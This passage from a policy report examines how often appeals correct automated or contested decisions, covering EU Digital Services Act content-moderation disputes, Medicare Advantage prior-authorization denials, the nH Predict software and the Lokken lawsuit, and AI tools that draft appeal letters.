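The same effect could harm the 1,000 people the agency wrongly refused. If a polite but useless process persuades them that the agency treated them fairly, fewer may appeal, and more of the errors will go uncorrected. The theory concerns people's beliefs about a procedure, so an agency can benefit from seeming fair, at least until people find out that it isn't.

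A better procedure would make people feel heard because someone actually uses what they say. For the same 2025 study, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about how they would challenge a finding from the holiday-rental software. The interviewees wanted to talk to officials to make sense of the decision, to get support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible. Such help would probably make people feel better treated, and could also lead to more appeals and give reviewers better evidence.

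### Which experiments measured an outcome

Dietvorst and colleagues measured the most concrete outcome, the accuracy of forecasts against students' actual scores. Brandimarte and colleagues measured what people disclosed, but not whether disclosing it harmed them. The slider experiments relied on ratings for their main results, and so did the appeal and oversight experiments by Vaccaro, Yurrita and their colleagues.

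Some studies of user control from 2025 and 2026 measure outcomes. Kaplan and colleagues counted the videos that TikTok showed to cloned accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues tracked whom people followed on X after their feeds changed. Only some of these changes in what people see and do amount to harm.

A comparable experiment on appeals would need real decisions. An agency could randomly choose half of the people it refuses and offer them a call from an adviser who helps them appeal. Independent experts could check a sample of files from both groups, including those of people who never appealed, to identify wrong refusals. The difference between the groups in the share of wrong refusals corrected would be the effect of offering the adviser's help. If the agency also asked everyone how fairly it had treated them, it could see whether people whose wrong refusals were not corrected still rated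 it as fair.

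## Appeals against content moderation under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which also requires the non-profiled feed, makes large online platforms publish how often people appeal against their decisions and win. Its appeal rules cover content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove or restrict posts, suspend accounts, or leave up something a user has reported. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

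### One photograph's way through the system

In 2025 Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. It showed a naked person with both nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require.

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must name the rule the post allegedly broke, disclose any use of automation and list the ways to object.

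Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so it cannot be fully automated. But a human reviewer is most useful when the user can supply information the software missed, and in October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's complaint process did not let Facebook and Instagram users explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. If so, the photographer could not have pointed out the blurring in a complaint. Meta has since promised to add a text box and accept up to three files. The Commission made that promise binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

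Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies, all currently free to users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. It must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to follow the ruling.

In December 2025, the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and judge whether the decision followed the platform's rules, taking human rights into account. They decided that Meta should restore the photo and show it only to adults, and Meta did so in March 2026. The case appears in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which gives an average wait of 65 days for a decision.

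Users can also sue at any stage, and a court can order the platform to comply, but few people would sue over one photograph. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues suggest that a well-reasoned ruling from a dispute body can encourage someone with a good case to go to court and deter someone with a weak one.

### What share of decisions appeals change

The blogger Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports that very large platforms (those with more than 45 million users in the EU) filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the original decisions (39.1 percent). In the same six months, users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 1,800 of the 27.6 million complaints that had failed. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 6,641 of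 them (85.5 percent) against the platform. The platforms reversed about 2,700 decisions themselves for every one that an outside body overturned.

The outside bodies therefore hardly affect the total. The share of all moderation decisions changed on appeal is roughly the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those that platforms reverse.

Platforms reversed 30 percent of the decisions that users appealed over two years, but the share of all decisions that users appealed is less certain. Platforms file their statements of reasons in a public database, which holds billions of entries. If platforms made 5 billion decisions in those two years, users appealed 3.3 percent of them, and appeals changed 1 percent of all decisions. If platforms made 20 billion, appeals changed 0.25 percent. Appeals probably change at most 1 percent of decisions.

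The available numbers do not match well enough to calculate a more exact figure. Some complaints concern posts that a platform left up, and those have no statement of reasons in the database. The database also conflicts with the platforms' own reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram disclosed extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports but none in the database. Maynard's 39.1 percent excludes Google Search's 17.8 million complaints because Google Search did not disclose how many succeeded. Adding the platforms' 7,770 outside disputes to the dispute bodies' own totals would count many cases twice.

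The reversal rate covers only the decisions that people chose to appeal, so it does not measure how often moderation decisions in general are wrong.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

An 85.5 percent success rate suggests that platforms are nearly always wrong when an outsider looks at their decisions. In most of the Appeals Centre's cases, though, nobody there could look at the content. If a platform has not sent it within 30 days, the Centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. (For a post that is still online, staff may use the link instead.)

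| Appeals Centre decisions, April 2025 to March 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

With defaults included, users won 88 percent of the time. In the cases that staff reviewed, they won 59 percent.

Even 59 percent is probably too high for the whole caseload, because the defaults are mostly account suspensions (about 5,000, by subtraction). The Centre saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases and overturned 35 percent of those decisions, compared with 52 percent for removed posts and 63 percent for posts left up. Applying each rate to the defaults of the same kind gives an overall figure of about 47 percent. This estimate is rough, and it would be too low if platforms tend to send the files for cases they expect to win.

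User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has the same problem. Eder and colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1 percent of those that involved substantive legal review. Among cases where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor.

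Platforms sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they cannot find the content, or send a profile description instead. YouTube's explanation in October 2025, reported by Black Belt News Network, was that the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for user data. YouTube and the Centre have since agreed terms for sharing data. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

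A default decision does not show that the platform was wrong, and it may not help the user, whose account stays suspended unless the platform chooses to restore it. The platform has little to lose by ignoring the request, because it owes the fee whatever the outcome and the ruling does not bind it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, lists unjustified account suspensions among the problems that Meta's November commitments do not solve.

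### Why reversal rates differ

In Maynard's figures, the shopping services reversed most of the decisions that people complained about: 93.5 percent at SHEIN, 90.3 percent at Google Shopping and 67.1 percent at Amazon. Many of these complaints probably concerned product listings that a seller could defend with a document or a corrected description. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent.

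YouTube's low rate could mean that its original decisions were better, that its users file weaker complaints, or that its reviewers are harder to persuade. YouTube seems to favour the second explanation. It imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, more than nine in ten of all such suspensions by very large platforms. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so the suspensions are weak evidence that the complaints were unfounded.

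The Appeals Centre's reviewed cases allow a better comparison, since the same staff judged the cases from every platform. The following table covers posts that users reported but platforms left up. The column for other subjects was calculated by subtraction from the Centre's figures.

| Platform | Overturned, hate speech | Overturned, other subjects | Overturned, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% of 565 | 63% of 205 | 71% |
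| TikTok | 83% of 291 | 41% of 273 | 63% |
| Facebook | 61% of 385 | 44% of 214 | 55% |
| YouTube | 58% of 192 | 29% of 35 | 53% |

Instagram has the worst overall rate, although TikTok's rate for hate speech was worse. Hate speech made up nearly three quarters of the Instagram cases and about half of the TikTok cases, which raises Instagram's overall rate. A platform's overall rate therefore depends partly on the kinds of cases people bring.

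The success rate also depends on who brings the dispute. Three organisations that monitor hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84 percent of its cases. Most of these concerned Slovak-language posts that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. People who track hate speech professionally can pick clear violations, so their success rate is weak evidence of how a dispute over the average reported post would end.

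Some subjects are also harder to moderate correctly than others. Among decisions to remove posts, the Centre overturned 65 percent of those about restricted goods, 48 percent of those about nudity and none of the 12 about misinformation. When users complained that a platform had left misinformation up, the Centre overturned 31 percent of the decisions. It thus mostly sided with platforms on misinformation, whether they had removed posts or left them up, perhaps because their rules prohibit only certain kinds of falsehood.

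### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

When a dispute body overturns a platform's decision, it only recommends restoring the content or account, although the Commission describes these bodies as "restoring content and accounts". The Appeals Centre still does not receive consistent data on what platforms do afterwards. User Rights routinely asks platforms what they did, and Eder and colleagues report its results in two forms.

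Platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9 percent of cases overall, close to 90 percent at TikTok and around 13 percent at Meta. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. On a narrower measure, the person complaining got what they asked for in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta.

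Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so both groups would gain from greater use of the dispute system. But this interest does not easily explain the contrast between platforms, because the same body produced the figures for both TikTok and Meta.

Many successful cases end without a ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider, and in 35.8 percent of completed cases the platform then reversed its decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. This is the best outcome for users, because it is quick and the platform has already agreed to it. It also suggests that some internal reviews fail because they lack the user's explanation, and a text box where users could give one would help.

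The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study that the European Commission published in November 2026, reached a similar but milder conclusion. It found that the mechanism works but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and good-faith cooperation. The study identified the implementation of rulings as one of five problem areas.

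### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta already had another kind of outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which it created and funds. The Board selects a small number of disputes about posts on Meta's platforms, and Meta has agreed to follow its ruling on each post. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but may decline. The Board and the Appeals Centre share a funding source, because the trust that administers the Board gave the Centre its founding grant, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains.

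The Appeals Centre made more than 10,000 non-binding decisions in a year, but it does not comment on general policy in them. Its ruling put one photograph back on Facebook, but the Centre did not ask Meta to stop removing other blurred nudes. The Board could ask for that, and if Meta agreed, photographers who had never appealed would benefit. The Board is therefore better placed to bring about system-level correction, although most people who appeal to it will never get a hearing.

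How much the Board's advice corrects depends on what Meta does with it. Meta publishes a status for each recommendation. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked one recommendation, about disclosing government requests to review content, as both "implementing in part" and "complete". It had expanded what it discloses in its transparency reports and considered its work on the recommendation finished. A tally of completed recommendations can therefore include advice that Meta followed only in part, and reading it as a count of policies changed in full would overstate the Board's influence.

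The dispute bodies have a slower way of influencing policy. The Appeals Centre gave examples from the three monitoring organisations' disputes to the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, for a report on systemic risks. The Act also lists complying with dispute bodies' decisions as one way for a very large platform to reduce such risks, so regulators have a reason to ask about rulings a platform ignores, even though no ruling is binding.

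### Persistent users and the question of fees

The appeals process favours persistent users. A user who wants an outside ruling has to know that dispute bodies exist, pick one, fill in a form and wait about two months. The Appeals Centre complains that platforms do little to tell users about these bodies, although the Act requires it. Users who find a body may still not get a ruling. User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of the rejected cases fell outside Article 21.

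Well-known users can get redress faster through publicity than through an appeal. In October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump. The suspension made headlines and Meta apologised. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) compares that case with those of organisations and individuals whose accounts Meta suspended without a clear reason. Critics say that queer and progressive accounts are often among them. This claim cannot be tested with the published reversal rates, because the figures do not record who the users are.

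Sullivan and colleagues make a nearly opposite complaint, that the system is too easy to use. They write from the perspective of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group whose member platforms pay the fees. Their main evidence is a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Access to an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate, but under particular conditions: the user paid a "not negligible" fee, refunded only if they won, the platform paid the body only if it lost, and the rulings were binding.

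The final law no longer made rulings binding, and it let dispute settlement bodies charge users a nominal fee or none. Competition between the bodies then eliminated the fee, since users choose which body to use and any that charges is at a disadvantage. Hungary's body, the last to charge users, dropped its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026.

The industry's argument about incentives is valid but incomplete. A platform that pays whether it wins or loses saves nothing by being right in a particular dispute. It saves money only by having fewer disputes, which it can achieve by moderating better or by hiding the link to the dispute bodies. Bringing back a fee for users would correct only part of this problem, and it would discourage people with little money who cannot be sure of winning. There is also little sign of widespread frivolous complaints, since users won 59 percent of the reviewed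 cases. Charging platforms more when they lose or send no evidence would be more promising, because it would make failing to respond expensive without discouraging anyone from appealing.

### People harmed by posts that stay up

The Act gives people who report a post the same appeal rights as people whose posts are removed. If only the second group could appeal, platforms would lean towards leaving posts up, because nobody could challenge them for doing so. In 39 percent of the Appeals Centre's eligible disputes, the user asked for a post to be taken down.

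Reporting has been the harder part. According to The Brussels Times, flagging illegal content on Facebook or Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta's prompts urged users to consult a lawyer first. Meta has committed to reducing this to two clicks. Someone still has to see the post and be willing to report it, and the people it attacks may have to read it several times to do so. Organisations can take over much of that work, which is the best argument in defence of persistent complainants. When digiQ files hundreds of disputes about attacks on Roma people, it acts for people who would otherwise have to object one by one.

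But winning a dispute rarely gets the post removed. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three monitoring organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram during and after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and decided all of them against Meta, but several of the comments were still online. Removing them would still be worthwhile, although most of their readers had probably seen them in the days after the match.

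## Appeals against health insurance denials in Medicare Advantage

Patients who appeal against American health insurers win far more often than people who appeal to social media platforms, but few patients appeal, so most denials stand. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers. These plans now cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US government's health insurance, which mainly serves people aged 65 and over.

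### Prior authorization and the levels of appeal

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before a treatment, or the insurer may refuse to pay for it. Insurers use it to check that care is medically necessary and to hold down costs. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires it for very few services.

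Suppose an 80-year-old woman breaks her hip, and her surgeon wants to send her from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for short-term nursing and therapy. The hospital sends the insurer a request with her records. Software may approve a routine request at once, check the records against the coverage rules, or predict how many days of care she will need. The insurer can then approve the request, refuse it, or approve part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

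If a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to cover care, the patient or their doctor can ask it to reconsider. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent review entity, an outside organisation that reviews it afresh. Further appeals can go to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, and finally a federal court. Patients whose insurer stops covering a stay already under way use a separate fast track, in which an outside organisation reviews the case first.

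Insurers do not have to report whether software influenced a denial, although a bill in Congress would require them to. The national figures therefore mix decisions by people with decisions by software.

### What appeals corrected in 2024

According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials they reconsidered.

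These rates imply about 472,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Appeals therefore changed about 9 percent of denials, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

As with content moderation, the overturn rate doesn't measure how often denials are wrong, since busy doctors probably appeal only their strongest cases. The total number of wrong denials depends mostly on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong, and no one has checked those.

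| If reviewers would have reversed this share of unappealed denials | Wrong denials nobody appealed | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 360,000 | 51% |
| 80.7% | About 2.9 million | 11.5% |

The last column assumes that every reversal corrected an error and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. On those assumptions, appeals might have corrected half of all wrong denials or only about one in nine.

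A reversal on appeal may not mean that the original denial was wrong. KFF points out that a request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service, in which case the insurer was right to refuse it on the file it had. Whether the insurer or the doctor's office was at fault makes little difference to a patient who needed the care, but it matters a lot for the remedy. A better reviewer could not approve a scan without the required documents, whereas software that flagged the missing documents before the insurer refused the request could make an appeal unnecessary.

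Some of the 380,000 reversals may also involve denials that insurers could have defended. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), KFF explains that a loss before the independent review entity hurts a plan's star rating, the government's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to give in to those it gets.

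Some people in the unappealed group may also have received their care another way, for example after their doctor sent a new request with the missing records. The 2.9 million figure is best read as an upper scenario, not an estimate.

Automatic outside review probably makes insurers take appeals more seriously. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices* (2026), KFF compared Medicare Advantage with two other markets in 2025. Insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. However, UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without automatic outside review, while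 the other Medicaid insurers with usable figures overturned 22 to 48 percent, so company policy matters too.

### Differences between insurers

In 2024 UnitedHealth denied the largest share of prior authorization requests and Elevance the smallest. That comparison is misleading because UnitedHealth requires approval for fewer services and exempts some doctors with good records, so the requests it still receives are probably harder cases. Comparing denials per enrollee is fairer.

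| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per enrollee | Share denied | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

Three of the four insurers denied about the same number of requests per enrollee. Centene denied almost three times as many per enrollee, and it overturned 95.5 percent of the denials that people appealed, the highest rate of any large insurer. An insurer that denies so many requests and overturns almost every denial that people appeal is either doing a poor job of asking for paperwork or denying requests too readily.

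Kaiser Permanente had the lowest appeal rate (1.6 percent) and the lowest overturn rate (51 percent), so appeals reversed fewer than one in 100 of its denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle many disagreements before anyone files a request. CVS had the highest appeal rate, 19.9 percent. Every insurer overturned at least 51 percent of the denials that were appealed, so appeals must have reversed at least 10 percent of CVS's denials. Patients' chances of getting a denial reversed can thus differ greatly between insurers, for reasons they would struggle to discover when choosing a plan.

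### Why the 2025 figures do not show a trend

Since 2026, insurers have had to post their prior authorization figures on their websites. KFF collected the first set, for 2025, and found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67 percent of appealed denials. Compared with 7.7 and 80.7 percent in 2024, these figures look sharply worse.

The 2024 and 2025 figures measure different things. The 2024 figures cover insurers generally and combine standard and urgent requests. The 2025 figures cover six large insurers, which together have 69 percent of enrollees, and their overturn rate is for standard requests only. Insurers also used different formats, and guidance telling them to include outside reviews in the appeal figure seems to have appeared only in early 2026.

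KFF also calculated the average denial rates for 2024 and 2025 differently. For 2024 it could add up actual requests, but most insurers posted only percentages for 2025, so it weighted those by enrolment. The choice of method can change the average even when insurers behave the same way. For example, if two insurers had equal enrolment and the 2024 request and denial rates of UnitedHealth and Elevance, weighting by enrolment would give an average denial rate of 8.5 percent. Pooling their requests would give 6.4 percent, because the insurer with Elevance's rates would handle three times as many requests as the other.

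The posted figures also leave out the appeal rate. An insurer that reports overturning no denials need not disclose whether it rejected a thousand appeals or received none. Without the number of appeals, nobody can repeat the 2024 calculation for 2025. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has proposed requiring insurers to publish counts, though still not by type of service.

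### Denials of care after a hospital stay

Figures by type of service exist for one month, June 2024. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests from that month in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) and a companion report. The review covered 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The last column below is the product of the two before it.

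| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients refused a skilled nursing facility were much more likely to win an appeal than those refused a long-term care hospital, but they appealed less often, so about the same share of denials was reversed in both groups.

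UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If patients appealed only strong cases, that could explain an overturn rate of 80 percent, but it is unlikely to explain one this high. The strength of the case probably hardly mattered, and nearly all the patients who did not appeal would also have got the care if UnitedHealth had applied the same standard to them.

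HHS OIG concluded, more cautiously, that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it expressed concern about denials that nobody appealed. It also found that insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. Nursing home residents are often among the frailest patients, and this gap existed even though all patients could appeal on the same terms.

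An insurer can save money by denying care first and reversing the denial if the patient appeals. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 nursing-facility stays. At the rates in the table, 18 patients appeal, 17 win, and the insurer avoids paying for 83 stays. At the $16,000 that traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023, the insurer would save about $1.3 million, minus whatever it spends on other care for those patients. The star rating does little to discourage this, because the insurer can protect its rating by conceding before a case reaches an outside reviewer.

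Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. Such a penalty would give insurers a reason to uphold weak denials, but the automatic outside review should catch many of those. HHS OIG wants CMS to collect data on individual requests and fix the faulty first reviews that lead to so many reversals. Hundreds of thousands of successful appeals a year have not brought about this kind of system-level correction. CMS neither accepted nor rejected OIG's recommendations.

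### nH Predict and the Lokken case

The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

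NaviHealth makes nH Predict, the software at issue in the best-known lawsuit over algorithmic insurance denials. The tool estimates how much care a patient should need after leaving hospital by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about 6 million earlier patients.

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in November 2023. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) described the two men whose estates brought the case. One of them, Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. In July 2022 UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying for his stay in a skilled nursing facility, although his doctor had ordered intensive physical therapy. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until he died.

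Dale Tetzloff had a stroke at 74, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare ended coverage after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer ended coverage again after a total of 40 days, so the appeal extended it by about three weeks. His care cost more than $70,000 over ten months.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, knowing that the tool was unreliable and that hardly anyone would appeal. They put its error rate at 90 percent and the share of policyholders who appeal at about 0.2 percent. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the 90 percent is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which makes it an overturn rate rather than an error rate.

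The 0.2 percent figure is also uncertain. Patients appealed 18 percent of nursing-facility denials in June 2024, and the 472,000 appeals in KFF's data would amount to 1.4 percent of all enrollees even if each came from a different person. Those figures cover requests for care that had not started, while Lokken and Tetzloff lost coverage partway through a stay. Appeals may be much rarer when coverage ends mid-stay, but no court has tested the 0.2 percent figure.

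UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, which are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that staff use it as a guide to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. But Potter cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT on internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the software projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If a court confirms that account, the word "guide" will be hard to defend, because a care coordinator who can depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours has very little discretion.

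### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim partly granted UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but he let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without questioning Medicare's rules.

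Patients normally have to finish Medicare's own appeals process before they can sue. The plaintiffs argued in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that this would be futile because UnitedHealth routinely issued a new denial after losing an appeal. Judge Tunheim found that the alleged worsening injuries and out-of-pocket costs amounted to irreparable harm. Humana, which faces a parallel lawsuit in Kentucky, disputed that finding in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). It argued that appealing works, because the plaintiffs suing it had won appeals.

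Humana's argument holds when an appeal concerns a single denial, but not for someone like Tetzloff, who needed 100 days of uninterrupted care and would have had to keep winning appeals to get it.

On a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Nobody has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence expressly left that question for later. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how staff incentives operated, but not the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what the company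 wanted from nH Predict but be unable to test its predictions.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the software cannot account for all of naviHealth's denials. According to sworn evidence that the plaintiffs did not rebut, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 68 and 73 percent of requests for those two kinds of care, about five times its denial rate for nursing facilities.

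*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027, more than four years after the complaint. Lokken and Tetzloff had already died, so their estates sued.

A class action could still help people whom the appeals process misses. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) sets out a theory that every class member overpaid for a plan that promised decisions by clinicians. On that theory, a patient would not need to have appealed, or perhaps even to have been ill, to receive compensation. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were asking the court to reject that defence on the grounds that it was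 raised too late.

### Why most patients do not appeal

Appealing is easiest for people who are well, understand insurance and have time, and few people leaving hospital for a nursing facility fit that description. The Lokken complaint alleges that UnitedHealth counted on patients' "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge and lack of resources" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2023). Whether UnitedHealth intended this is for the court to decide, but patients face these obstacles either way.

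Lack of awareness is one obstacle to appealing. A quarter of insured adults told KFF that they had trouble understanding particular terms their insurer used, and a patient who doesn't know what "adverse determination" means may not realise that she can contest one. Chronic illness adds to the work of dealing with an insurer. Four in ten insured adults with a chronic condition called prior authorization their biggest health care burden apart from cost, according to KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026).

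Doctors and hospitals can appeal on a patient's behalf, which ought to help those who are too ill to do it themselves, but appeals take staff time. The inspector general found an appeal rate of 36 percent for long-term care hospitals, where an average stay costs $43,000, and 18 percent for nursing facilities. These figures fit the idea that people appeal when enough is at stake, though most denials went unchallenged even for long-term care hospitals.

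KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average. Many Medicare Advantage enrollees pay a daily charge for a hospital stay, so the woman with the broken hip may pay for each day she waits to leave, while getting less of the therapy she needs to walk again. Her family could instead take her home, or pay the facility themselves and hope to recover the money. If she won the appeal later, she would still have missed about a week of rehabilitation.

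Insurers take a median of about a day to answer the first request. Since January 2026, they have had to decide standard requests within 7 days instead of 14. Faster first answers shorten the wait for patients whose requests are approved, but they help much less when a request is wrongly refused, because the patient still has to appeal.

### Appeal letters drafted by AI

Language models can do some of the work of an appeal. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable turn a denial letter and a patient's details into a draft appeal, and a general chatbot can do much the same. A good draft answers the insurer's stated reason, cites the relevant coverage rule and lists the records to attach. The list may be the most useful part, because missing documents could explain many reversals. The patient or doctor still has to check the letter, because a model can invent a medical reference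 or misstate a diagnosis.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of similar patients with and without such a tool, so it is unclear whether these services raise appeal rates or success rates. A service's own success rate is poor evidence, because one that won 80 percent of its Medicare Advantage appeals would only have matched the 2024 average, and its customers may have had unusually strong cases or been unusually determined.

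The national appeal rate up to 2024 shows no sign of an effect from chatbots or dedicated appeal services. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, then fell to 11.5 percent in 2024, when chatbots were already widely used. However, dedicated appeal services were still new, and even 10,000 extra appeals would have raised the rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

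In Medicare Advantage, the case for AI drafting tools is strongest where they lead people to appeal who otherwise would not have. If AI drafting had made every one of the 472,000 appeals in 2024 succeed, it would have added about 91,000 reversals. Doubling the number of appeals would have added more than that if at least one in five of the new appeals had succeeded.

A website that patients have to find themselves will mostly help those who already know they can appeal. A hospital could reach many more patients by running the software on every denial it receives and giving a doctor the draft to check and sign. The patient would then get an appeal by default, even if she was too ill to open the denial letter. Insurers would probably automate their replies in turn, but in Medicare Advantage any denial they upheld would still go to an outside reviewer.

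## Automated welfare debts and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

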